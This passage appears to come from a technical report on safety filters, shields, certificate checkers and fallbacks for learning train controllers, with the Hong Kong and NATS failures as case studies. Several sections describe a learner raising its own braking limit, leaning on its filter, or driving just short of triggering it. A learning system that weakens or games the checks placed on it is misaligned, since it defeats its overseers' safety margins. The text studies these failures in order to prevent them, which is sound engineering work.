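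Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate could add 6 litres before the valve could close again. The program derived the 93-litre limit by calculating what could happen in later seconds, so nobody had to write it into the rules.

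A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield enforce the rules and block an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model.

The guarantee holds only under the model. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow from 93 litres even though the shield works as designed. The model must include every event that can happen, but it must also be small enough for the program to search. The game for the water tank had 602 states, and one for a railway junction with a dozen trains would have far more.

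### Control barrier functions

For a quantity that changes smoothly, such as speed, a filter can adjust a command instead of rejecting it. Control barrier functions do this with one inequality. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind.

Engineers choose a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then permits only commands for which

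d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin *h* changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that a common choice is α(*h*) = *ch*, where *c* is a positive constant. The margin then never falls below *h*(0)e^(−*ct*), so it stays positive if it starts positive.

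For a train at speed *v* with distance *s* left and guaranteed deceleration *b*, a natural choice is the distance left over after a full stop:

*h* = *s* − *v*²/(2*b*)

(This leaves out the 3-second delay to keep the formula short.) If the train accelerates at *a*, then *s* shrinks at the rate *v* and *v* grows at the rate *a*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *a* gives

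*a* ≤ *b*(*ch*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the limit for a train at 40 metres per second with *b* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1 per second.

| Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration permitted, m/s² | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 800 m | +0.70 | The train may speed up |
| 400 m | 0 | It may hold its speed |
| 200 m | −0.35 | It must brake at half the guaranteed rate |
| 0 m | −0.70 | It must brake at the full guaranteed rate |

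With 200 metres to spare, the filter changes a learner's command of +0.3 to −0.35, the closest value it permits, but passes a command of −0.5 unchanged. Doubling *c* would halve the distance at which each limit applies, but the train would then have to brake more abruptly.

When a system takes several commands at once, the filter finds the closest permitted combination by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that this problem may have no solution when the safety limits conflict with what the equipment can do. For instance, a train with no spare distance must brake at 0.7, but wet leaves may limit it to 0.5. Before relying on the filter, engineers therefore have to show that in every safe state the brakes can deliver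 at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

### What the learner must not be able to change

All these calculations depend on the guaranteed deceleration. Suppose a railway lets the learner update that number, since the train can measure its deceleration at every stop. After a dry summer, the learner raises it from 0.7 to 0.9. From 40 metres per second, the filter now calculates a stopping distance of

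40 × 3 + 40²/(2 × 0.9) = 120 + 889 = 1,009 metres

The filter therefore lets the train run 254 metres closer to the limit than before. On dry rails the train still stops in time, and the logs show no problem. The first time the rails are wet, the brakes deliver only 0.7 m/s². The filter intervenes with 1,009 metres left, and the train passes the end of its movement authority at 19 m/s (68 km/h).

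Nothing in this example malfunctioned. The learner correctly estimated the deceleration the brakes usually deliver, but the filter needs the deceleration they will deliver in the worst conditions it has to cover. That value cannot be learned from dry stops, however many there are.

The learner must therefore have no way to change:

- the guaranteed deceleration or the assumed delay before the brakes act
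- speed limits, the end of the movement authority or the track map
- the calibration of the sensors that the filter uses, or the margins for their errors
- the filter's own settings, including its rules, its model of the surroundings and its switching margin
- whether the filter is on.

Engineers can keep these values in memory that the learner's software cannot write to, and change them only by releasing a new version. They also have to prevent the learner from changing the values indirectly. A learned estimate of a freight train's weight can safely guide the train's fuel-saving plan, but if the same estimate were used to calculate the table of braking distances, the learner would again control its own limit.

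A railway could make an exception for changes in the cautious direction by letting a learned estimate lower the assumed deceleration but never raise it. But lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 lengthens the stopping distance from 40 metres per second by 190 metres, so a train that had 1,300 metres left and was obeying the old limit would suddenly exceed the new one. The filter would then brake it at once, unnecessarily. The new value should take effect only when the train next has enough distance to meet the new limit.

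Keeping the learner away from these parameters does not make them correct. If leaves on the rails reduce the true deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the train needs 1,720 metres to stop, and a filter that assumes 0.7 m/s² will act far too late. The main objection to safety filters is that they replace trust in the learner with trust in a model and a set of sensors. ATP may not help either, because if the filter uses the same guaranteed deceleration as ATP, both will be wrong at the same time.

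Engineers can examine a single number, the guaranteed deceleration, much more easily than a neural network. They can test the brakes on greased rails, add a margin, and have the performance monitor compare the measured deceleration with the guaranteed one whenever a train brakes fully. A single result below 0.7 would show that the filter's assumption was false, perhaps long before an accident did. Giving the filter its own sensors also helps, since a filter that shares the learner's position sensor cannot detect that sensor's errors.

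### Checking evidence supplied by the AI

The distance to the next obstacle is harder to obtain than speed or position, because a camera-based system has to interpret an image. Simplex does not solve this problem because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it provides a second controller but usually no second perception system. Safety therefore still depends on the software interpreting the sensor data correctly.

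They argue that a conventional filter for a self-driving car can have at most two of three properties: being simple enough to verify, not intervening needlessly, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple filter that brakes for a few nearby reflections will stop the car in every snowfall, while one that ignores them may miss a motorcycle. A filter that can tell snow from motorcycles is too complex to verify.

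Their solution is *certified control*, in which the AI interprets the scene and sends the filter a *certificate* containing its proposed action and the sensor readings that show the action is safe. The filter, here called a checker, only has to verify this evidence. The sensors sign their readings electronically, so the AI can select readings but cannot invent them.

In the snow example, the AI removes the points it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest as its certificate. The checker tests whether the remaining points all lie beyond the stopping distance, span the whole lane, and have small enough gaps between them. A laser pulse that returns from far away has crossed empty space, so a dense set of distant points proves that no obstacle larger than the gaps is in the way. If the AI mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, this leaves a hole in the pattern and the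 checker rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted valid certificates in the confetti and rejected those from an AI they had altered to overlook the cables. They proved the checker's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The software that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines, including libraries.

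The checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss tall, thin objects. It also uses the stopping distance. As in the braking example, if a learner could reduce that value, the checker would approve certificates that prove too little.

The International Union of Railways (UIC) has tried the same approach on images of track. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes a design in which a neural network marks the path of the rails in one camera's image. A conventional program then looks for the rails along that path in a second camera's image and checks that they are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that they curve no more than real track does. The program reports the track as clear only as far as it can confirm both rails.

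The network learned from 650 images produced by a train simulation game and reached about 90 per cent accuracy, which is far too low for safety to depend on. The safety argument relies instead on the claim that only clear track can look like two such parallel lines. That claim seems too strong, because a rock between the rails or a load hanging above them might hide neither rail. CLEARSY, the company that did the work, says in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) that the test demonstrated the approach's reliability. Henon more cautiously calls it a proof of concept with poor accuracy at a distance. He adds that the method works best where an answer is easier to verify than to find.

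### Two studies of signs and signals

KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for trains, applied certified control to a freight locomotive in a shunting yard. In *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) tested the approach on three similar-looking signs. One means "stop" and the other two permit movement. Each sign shows two matching shapes, and the signs differ in the angle of those shapes.

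An image-recognition network, YOLOv8, finds a sign and labels it. The certificate consists of the image, the label and a box around the sign. The checker traces the outlines inside the box and looks for two non-overlapping shapes of similar size and direction. Their angle must be close to 0, 45 or 90 degrees, depending on the label.

Because few suitable railway images exist, Roßbach and Leuschel pasted 74,935 distorted signs onto frames from cab videos. The smallest of three network versions made 17,440 false detections, and the checker removed all but one. Across all three versions, the checker cut the total from 30,619 to two. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, less time than the network took.

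The checker also rejected 7,661 of the smallest network's 40,563 correct detections, which lowered the share of signs correctly found from 54 to 44 per cent. The published recall figures, 0.71 and 0.66, are higher and do not match the paper's own counts. Rejecting a permission sign would only delay a train, but rejecting a stop sign could cause a collision. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other safeguards, such as a map of where signs should appear. They have not yet verified the checker, which relies on a general-purpose image library.

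*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) tested a map and a checker together in a simulation of the yard. The simulation used a mathematical model built in ProB, a tool for checking and simulating formal models. At each step, it gave the real network an image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. A shield compared the network's detections with the map, ignored signals reported in the wrong place, and stopped the train if the network found no signal where one should be.

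Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination. Each ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

| Shield | Certificate checker | Runs without danger | Distance travelled, model units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100% | 6 |
| Off | Permission signals only | 100% | 6 |
| Off | All signals | 63.2% | 221 |
| On | Off | 82.8% | 248 |
| On | Permission signals only | 80.4% | 247 |
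| On | All signals | 63.0% | 217 |

The perfect scores are worthless because false stop signals halted the train almost immediately. Surprisingly, adding the full checker to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that changed to "stop" after the network had correctly read them as permitting movement. The shield's requirement was already met because the network had found a signal there, so when the checker wrongly rejected the new stop signal, the train ran past it.

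The checker should therefore have applied only to evidence that lets a train move. A false "stop" delays a train by minutes, so the train can obey it without proof. Most of the lost safety returned when the checker applied only to permission signals, which supports this. However, the difference between 80.4 and 82.8 per cent could be due to chance with 500 runs, so the checker did not measurably improve on the shield alone.

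Even the best useful setting led to danger in about one run in six. This result reflects a weak network and a simple simulation that used randomly chosen images instead of continuous journeys. It also shows the limit of certified control for perception. A certificate can support a claim that a sign is present, but if the network misses the sign, there is no certificate to check. A safer design would require fresh proof of permission throughout the approach and treat its absence as "stop". Where ETCS sends the movement authority by radio, the train does not need to read the signal from an image.

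Both studies used frozen networks. A checker helps with an online learner because it applies the same test to every version, but drift in the network could still increase the number of missed signs.

### The cost of caution

A cautious filter keeps trains further apart, so fewer can use the line. For example, suppose trains 200 metres long travel at 40 metres per second, each far enough back to stop before the current position of the one ahead. With a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², they can pass a given point every 37 seconds. At 0.9 m/s², they could pass every 30 seconds, which is 21 per cent more trains. Station stops and older signalling reduce the gain on real lines, but there is still real pressure to raise the guaranteed deceleration, and months of dry-weather data would seem to justify it.

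Engineers can recover part of this capacity without letting the learner change the limit. They could approve one deceleration for wet rails and a higher one for dry rails, with a verified rule that selects the higher one only when independent sensors confirm that the rails are dry. The learner can also help within the limits by braking at the same point every time, which reduces the slack needed in the timetable.

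If a filter stops trains several times a day without good reason, staff will be tempted to loosen its settings or bypass it. The number of unnecessary interventions therefore matters as much as the number of dangers the filter prevents. Roßbach and Leuschel's checker would fail by this standard, because it rejected nearly a fifth of the smallest network's correct detections.

### Learning to lean on the filter

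A learner that trains behind a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe commands, may never learn to avoid those commands itself. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on whether the learner is rewarded or penalized when a command is replaced. If the learner receives the reward earned by the replacement, training does not discourage the unsafe command, which may become part of the learner's best policy. If it receives a penalty instead, it may still choose some unsafe commands after training.

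If a controller learns to rely on its filter, the dangerous failure rate can rise even though the filter itself has not changed. This matters because engineers usually count the two as two layers of protection. Suppose the filter fails to act on one unsafe command in 100,000. If the controller issues such a command once in 1,000 hours, the dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If it relies on the filter to brake at every station and issues ten an hour, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 10,000 times as high.

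A controller that trains with a rule-based filter, as Sophia University's train-driving controller does, may behave very differently without it. Engineers can check by switching the filter off in a simulator and counting the unsafe commands. On a working railway, they can limit the number of interventions per hour and stop the learning when a train exceeds that limit. Penalising each intervention also helps, although the learner may then constantly drive just short of triggering the filter. It is safest to keep automatic train protection (ATP) as a separate layer below the filter and to ensure that the learner does not rely on ATP interventions in normal driving.

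### Safe moves that end in deadlock

A filter can block every unsafe command and still bring traffic to a standstill, because each train may be waiting for another to move. Even a single filtered vehicle can get stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that the filter can create new resting points, where the system settles instead of reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) reports that it can also create limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same motion indefinitely.

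A shield's rules can forbid deadlock. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) does this in the railway simulator Flatland, for trains that each have their own shield and do not communicate while running.

Separate shields tend to be too cautious. Suppose two trains face each other at opposite ends of a single track. Either may enter if the other waits, but they must not both enter. If each train's shield has to guard against anything the other train might do, it must keep its own train out. Both trains then wait, even though one could safely enter.

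Adalat and colleagues solve this with *contracts*. For example, one shield might guarantee that its train always gives way, so the other shield can let its train go. Before training, a program checks that the guarantees in a contract together imply the overall rule, and that the shields can keep them whatever permitted actions the trains choose. It checks the guarantees together because each may depend on the others. Each shield must also be able to compute its restrictions from what its train can observe.

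For Flatland, the overall rule was that no train may ever become deadlocked. The program examined 4,097 possible contracts and certified 337 as safe. During training, another program tried different certified ones and favoured those under which the trains earned the most reward. Across the simulators where ordinary separate shields were usable, including Flatland, contracts earned more reward than those shields and came close to the results of central control.

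The Flatland test had only two trains of equal speed on a grid of 7 by 3 cells, with no breakdowns and at most 12 steps. Maze-Flatland ran up to 80 trains with breakdowns. If each train can be in 100 positions, two trains have 10,000 possible combinations and 80 trains have 10¹⁶⁰. No program can check that many one by one, so a real railway would have to divide its network into small areas and certify both the areas and the boundaries between them.

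Ruling out deadlock also does not ensure that trains arrive. Shields of this kind enforce only rules whose violation becomes visible after a finite time. They cannot enforce "every train eventually arrives", because a train that has waited for a day might still arrive tomorrow. Engineers can replace this rule with "every train arrives within two hours", but no shield can guarantee it when a breakdown blocks the only track.

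Despite its small scale, the Flatland work suggests a sensible role for online learning in traffic control. The learner would choose among rules that engineers had already certified, and no update could add a new one. Adalat and colleagues prove that changing contracts in this way is safe if the change happens only between runs, when the simulator resets. A railway does not reset, so a change would have to wait until the trains' positions already satisfied the new contract, for example when the single track and its approaches were empty.

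## What takes over when the learning controller is switched off?

When a performance monitor or safety filter finds that a learning controller is unfit to run a train, something else has to take over. The fallback may be an emergency brake, another controller, a set of fixed rules or a person. Fallbacks can fail too, and official reports from Hong Kong and Britain describe two that did.

### Five kinds of fallback

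The times in this table are rough estimates for a metro.

| Fallback | What it needs | How fast it takes over | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Working brakes and a safe place to stop | Brakes act in a few seconds; the train stops in under a minute | A blocked line, and perhaps passengers stuck in a tunnel |
| Conventional controller | A separate program with up-to-date data | Under a second if it is already running, much longer if it must start | A less efficient ride, and a second program to maintain |
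| Last accepted frozen version | Stored parameters that still suit the line | Under a second if already loaded | The loss of recent learning; it may share the learner's faults |
| Reduced service under fixed rules | Rules prepared for speed, spacing and routes | Minutes | Fewer trains |
| Human control | A trained person, current information and enough time | Seconds for an alert driver, minutes for a dispatcher | Staff and regular practice |

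The best fallback depends on why the learner failed. If last night's update was bad, the last accepted frozen version should drive well. If the position sensor reads 2 metres short, the frozen version receives the same false reading and also stops in the wrong place. If the brakes have worn, the frozen version may do worse than the learner, which had adapted to them. A conventional controller with its own position sensor would cope with the first two faults, but worn brakes affect every fallback that uses them.

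Traffic management often already has a conventional fallback. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, which monitors traffic in real time and offers dispatchers alternative routes. If a learning controller failed there, dispatchers could go back to a tool like this, provided the railway had kept it running and they still knew how to use it.

Reduced service is slower to arrange, and it's easy to underestimate how much disruption it causes. Suppose a metro normally runs 30 trains an hour, each carrying 1,000 people, and its fixed rules allow one train every five minutes. The 12 trains an hour that remain have no room for 18,000 of the usual passengers. The rules might be adequate on a quiet Sunday, but at rush hour the platforms could become dangerously crowded within minutes.

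### Stopping one train and stopping a network

Stopping is usually right for a single train in danger, although the trains behind it have to stop too. The brakes are simple, engineers have tested them for decades, and a stationary train can't run past a signal.

The South China Morning Post reported one such case in Hong Kong, where couplings between two carriages failed and triggered the emergency brake. The train stopped in a tunnel, the line closed for several hours while staff removed the train, and passengers had to look for buses. After another accident, at Yau Ma Tei station, dozens of passengers left the train through an emergency exit and walked along the tunnel. *Lawmakers grill MTR Corporation over November train accident*, in The Standard, reports that a legislator asked the operator whether it would stop other trains nearby if people were in the tunnel. If it does, one stopped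 train soon causes several others to stop.

If a shared controller fails and every train stops at once, there may not be enough platforms for them. Suppose a line has 20 stations, a trip in one direction takes 40 minutes, and trains run every 90 seconds. About 27 trains are travelling in that direction, but there are only 20 platforms, so at least seven would be stuck between stations. A better fallback would bring each train to a platform before stopping it, but some controller would have to keep working for a few more minutes. The seven extra trains would also have to wait for others to unload and move on.

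Delays spread in the same way. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025) that one local schedule change in a densely used network can affect the whole flow of traffic for some time afterwards. Equipment can also connect lines. On 16 October 2018, signalling faults affected four Hong Kong metro lines, and Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported delays of more than six hours. The lines had signalling from two suppliers, joined through their sector computers, according to *Highlights of RB’s work*, from Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD).

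### Aircraft and power grids have to keep going

An aircraft in flight can't brake to a stop as a train can, so if its learning controller fails, another controller must keep it stable until it lands, perhaps with less precise handling. NASA's NF-15B could switch back to its conventional controls for this reason.

Air traffic control is in a similar position. It can keep aircraft on the ground, but those already in the air still need directions. When Britain restricted flights in August 2023, the limits covered only departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so aircraft from elsewhere kept arriving.

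Shutting down a power grid causes a blackout. The grid also keeps changing when nobody is controlling it, because electricity shifts to other lines as soon as one disconnects. Suppose three similar lines each carry 600 megawatts and can safely carry 800. If one disconnects, the other two carry 900 each. They heat up and sag, and if one of them also disconnects, the last line has to carry all 1,800.

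Grid operators therefore try to run the network so that it can survive the loss of any one element, which the grid in this example could not. If a learning controller fails while the grid can survive such a loss, keeping every setting unchanged may be a good fallback for the first few minutes. If the failed controller has already overloaded a line, a person or an automatic system has to reduce the load before protective equipment disconnects the line.

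### How quickly must the fallback act?

A fallback prevents harm only if

*t*(detection) + *t*(decision) + *t*(switchover) < *t*(hazard)

The last term is the time from the start of the fault until even a working fallback could no longer prevent harm. Engineers should use the longest credible value for each term on the left and the shortest credible value for the one on the right, because with averages the fallback would take over too late in many cases.

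Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use a related quantity for power grids called the *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will overheat in 15 minutes and a power station takes 10 minutes to reduce its output, the operator has 5 minutes to decide.

For a railway example, take a train approaching a terminus at 20 metres per second. The learning controller should start braking 250 metres before the stopping mark, for a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. Because of a fault, it holds its speed instead. The fallback can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared and so needs 200 metres. The train covers the 50 metres between the two points in 2.5 seconds, which is the time available. (The brakes' own delay moves both points back equally, so it does not change the result.)

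Suppose the conventional controller is already running on current data. Every half second, a monitor compares the learner's commands with the expected braking. It requires two bad readings in a row, which takes up to 1 second. The decision takes 0.1 seconds and the switchover takes 0.2. After 1.3 seconds the train has covered 26 metres, and the conventional controller can still stop it on the mark by braking at about 0.9.

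| Fallback | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller, already running | 1.3 s | Stops on the mark |
| Driver in the cab who reacts in 5 seconds | 5 s | Stops 50 metres past it |
| Conventional controller that needs 10 seconds to start | 11.1 s | Stops 172 metres past it |

ATP should brake the train before the last two results can happen, but the railway would then be relying on its final layer of protection to deal with a fault that the fallback was supposed to handle.

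Designers can also give the fallback more time by making the learner more cautious. If the learner normally starts braking 300 metres out, the fallback has 5 seconds instead of 2.5. Each trip into the station then takes 2.5 seconds longer, which passengers would hardly notice at one terminus, but the delay adds up over the stops on a busy line.

### Changing controllers without a jolt

Even when the switchover happens in time, the two controllers may issue different commands. If the learning controller is braking at 0.6 metres per second squared and the conventional controller commands an acceleration of 0.2, an instant switch could throw standing passengers off balance.

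Controllers that add up past errors can cause a worse jump. A common type calculates its command as

*a* = *Ke* + *I*

where *e* is the target speed minus the actual speed, *K* is a fixed gain, and *I* is a running total that grows for as long as the error lasts. The total normally corrects a small persistent error, such as one caused by a gradient. While the controller is on standby, however, its commands have no effect, so the error may persist and the total keeps growing. Suppose the learner deliberately drives 1 metre per second below the standby's target, and the total grows by 0.02 each second. After one minute it has reached 1.2. With *K* = 0.3, the conventional controller would start by commanding an acceleration of 1.5, probably more than the train can deliver.

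Engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*. While the conventional controller waits, its software keeps resetting the total to

*I* = *a*(learner) − *Ke*

If the learner is commanding 0.1, then *I* = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the conventional controller's first command is also 0.1. Its commands then move gradually towards the value it would have produced on its own.

A smooth start is wrong if the learner's last command is dangerous. In the terminus example, building up the braking over one second uses about as much distance as a further half-second delay. The total delay would be 1.8 seconds, still within the limit of 2.5. If less time were left, the fallback would have to brake at once, despite the jolt.

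Repeated switching is another problem. Suppose software switches to the conventional controller when the uncertainty in a train's position exceeds 2 metres, and back when it falls below 2 metres. If the uncertainty hovers around 2 metres, the software might switch every few seconds. *Hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning, can reduce this. The software could switch to the conventional controller at 2 metres but return only after the uncertainty has stayed below 1 metre for a minute.

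This works for position uncertainty, which does not depend on which controller is driving, but it works badly for stopping error. Suppose a bad update pushes the average error above 40 centimetres, the conventional controller takes over, and the error falls below 20. The conventional controller produced that improvement, and the learner is as bad as before. If the learner returns, the error rises again and the cycle repeats, though more slowly than with a single threshold. The software should therefore require evidence about the learner itself before returning control to it, such as a comparison of the commands it produces while it is not driving. The software could also allow one automatic return a day and leave any further return to an engineer.

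### The standby computer on the Tsuen Wan line

Early on 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, was practising for a failure of the Tsuen Wan line's new signalling system, which was not yet in passenger service. The system had three computers for each stretch of line. The first controlled the trains, and the second, a *hot standby*, stayed synchronised with it. The third, a *warm standby*, received only some of the first computer's data and was to take over if both of the others failed. MTR ran 34 trains to simulate both failing at rush hour.

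After the third computer took over, a train entering Central station at 19 km/h collided with a train leaving over the same crossover at 31 km/h. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and knocked two of the other train's wheel assemblies off the rails. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. One had pressed the emergency stop button, but too late, according to EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

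The cause was a precaution the designers took with the data that the first computer sent to the third every 100 milliseconds. They left out six kinds of data, including data on *conflict zones*, the places where only one train may be at a time, so that a fault in the first two computers would not spread to the third. When the third computer took over, it was supposed to rebuild the missing records by combining readings from trackside equipment with its own stored map.

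Because of a programming error made in July 2017 that affected conflict zones, the computer that took over had no record of the one at Central. Its train protection therefore let both trains in, and they collided. When investigators ran the same software in simulators with the same trains and positions, the collision happened again.

Several checks could have caught the error. The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive but did not mention conflict zones, so the people checking the software had nothing to compare it with. EMSD also found that the contractor had never fully simulated conflicting routes after a double failure, either in the factory or on site. EMSD lists nine drills, and the first eight went smoothly, but it describes only the ninth as a failure of these zone computers. An independent safety assessor had warned since October 2018 about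 weaknesses in the software's development. An independent software audit due in February 2019 was late, though EMSD's consultant thought it might have missed the error anyway.

The third computer was there to keep trains running through a rare double failure. Felix Schmid, one of the experts EMSD consulted, said MTR had asked for it to meet strict availability targets. Another of the experts found that nobody had clearly shown that it was needed or what benefit it brought. According to a Legislative Council paper, MTR and the contractor agreed after the collision not to use it when the new signalling entered service. Removing a fallback can therefore make a railway safer if nobody has tested that fallback properly.

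### Two processors and one flight plan

Britain's air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Software at NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, was calculating where the flight would leave UK airspace. It matched the code DVL, for Deauville in France, to a DVL in the airline's original plan that meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry, and it shut down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers.

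A backup processor took over at once, received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) notes that the two processors stood in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. Their separation protected against a fire or a broken component, but not against a flight plan that made the shared software shut down.

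NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the program. The system had processed over 15 million plans since September 2018 without this error. By the 3/*n* rule, this record rules out only failure rates above one in 5 million plans. At the system's average of about 8,300 plans a day, that could still mean a failure every 20 months.

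Two further fallbacks remained. The air traffic system held flight data for the next four hours, but the data became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. Staff could also type in flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00.

The timing condition failed by a wide margin, as these times from NATS's own investigation show.

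| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both processors stop |
| 09:06 | Engineers on site call a specialist, who helps remotely |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives to restart the hardware |
| 12:32 | The four hours of stored data run out |
| 12:39 | A design expert contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the flight plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

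The restarts failed because the flight plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped the processor each time it reconnected. The manufacturer found a way round this in only 19 minutes, and processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first call. If that call had come an hour into the failure, processing would have resumed at 11:20 at the same pace, before the stored data ran out. This estimate may be optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes through tests that morning.

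The shutdown protected safety, and the Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for days, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. In railway terms, the design was fail-safe, but the service needed it to be fail-operational.

### Backups that are too similar, and backups that are too different

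Neither accident involved learning, but together they show how hard it is to decide how different a backup should be from the primary. Britain's backup was so similar to the primary that one input stopped both. Hong Kong's designers deliberately made the third computer different, and the extra code this required contained the error that caused the accident. Independence protects against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components, but it also adds more to test.

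A frozen copy of a learning controller is closer to the British backup, because it usually runs the same program on the same sensor data as the learner, though with different parameters. A badly formed message that crashes one will probably crash the other a moment later. A conventional controller written by another team is less likely to share that fault, though it may still rely on the same sensors, track map and power supply.

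One remedy is to withhold from the backup any input that has just crashed the primary. The manufacturer of the British system agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. It is difficult, though, because later messages may depend on an earlier one, as the manufacturer pointed out, and NATS said that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. On a train, skipping one of many position readings does little harm, but skipping a new speed restriction could be deadly. If the backup cannot safely ignore a message, it should go straight to a simpler mode, such as slowing the train to a speed that is safe without that information.

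NATS backs up its most safety-critical systems, including radio and radar, with different software, but says the cost of developing, integrating and assuring it is the main obstacle to doing so for other systems. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that used different backup software for flight plans. A railway could limit this cost by making the second program much simpler than the first, since a fallback only has to get the train to the next platform safely.

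The switchover also needs its own tests, because a computer that works perfectly alone may fail when it takes over from another. Engineers can first switch controllers in a simulator at thousands of random moments, with trains on crossovers, temporary speed limits in force and sensors out of order. They can then repeat the test with one train on an empty line before adding others. After each switch, the new controller should compare the data it holds with the data it should hold. At Central, the third computer could have counted its conflict zones, found fewer than on its stored map, and held every train until the numbers matched.

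Planned switchovers in ordinary service would add evidence. If each of 100 trains used its fallback for one trip a week, the railway would record 5,200 switchovers a year. With no failures, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about one in 1,700. But these tests can become outdated. If the learner gradually starts approaching stations faster, the fallback has to take over at speeds the tests never covered. Engineers should therefore test up to the limits the safety filter enforces, not just at the speeds the learner currently uses.

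### When a person takes over

People can handle situations that no program's rules cover, but they need time to understand what is happening, and the British failure shows how much work they can do. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, intended for correcting the few plans that the software rejected. Together they handled 60 plans an hour, or about one every seven minutes at each terminal. Handling the 800 plans of a typical busy hour would have taken more than 90 terminals. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter complete plans.

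NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity during the seven busiest months, for £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was too expensive and too risky, since more manual entry would also mean more errors. On cost alone, the case against the extra staff was less clear, because one failure on the scale of August 2023 costs as much as employing them for seven to nine years, and the software had been in use for only five.

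Typing flight plans is simpler than dispatching trains, so these figures probably overstate how well a human fallback would work on a railway. Suppose a learning traffic controller fails with 20 trains in its area. In 10 minutes, a freight train will reach the last loop where it can let an express pass. The dispatcher has to set the new route at least 2 minutes before the freight train arrives, and setting it takes 30 seconds, so the dispatcher must decide within 7.5 minutes. If they need 3 minutes to understand the situation and 90 seconds for each train, they can deal with only two other trains first. A screen that listed trains by decision deadline would help, because the most urgent train may not be the most delayed.

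Handing over to staff is harder when trains share a learned update. Suppose each of 100 trains hands over once in 1,000 hours, and each handover takes 5 minutes. If handovers are independent, one occurs about every 10 hours, and a single person can cope. If a bad update makes all 100 trains hand over together, they create more than eight hours of work, which a staffing plan based on the average would not cover. The trains should therefore go automatically to platforms and wait there, so that staff can restart them one at a time.

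Staff also lose practice when a controller works well. If it fails once in 5,000 hours and a dispatcher works 1,600 hours a year, that dispatcher will face a failure about once in three years. The dispatcher may also have lost *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of where the trains are and what will happen next. If the learner has been compensating for worn brakes, a driver may take over without knowing how weak the brakes have become. The handover display should show this compensation as well as the train's speed and position.

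A person watching the automation may not intervene in time. At Central, a driver saw the danger and pressed the button, but the trains still collided. EMSD's railway consultants concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected more of the drivers or control-room staff.

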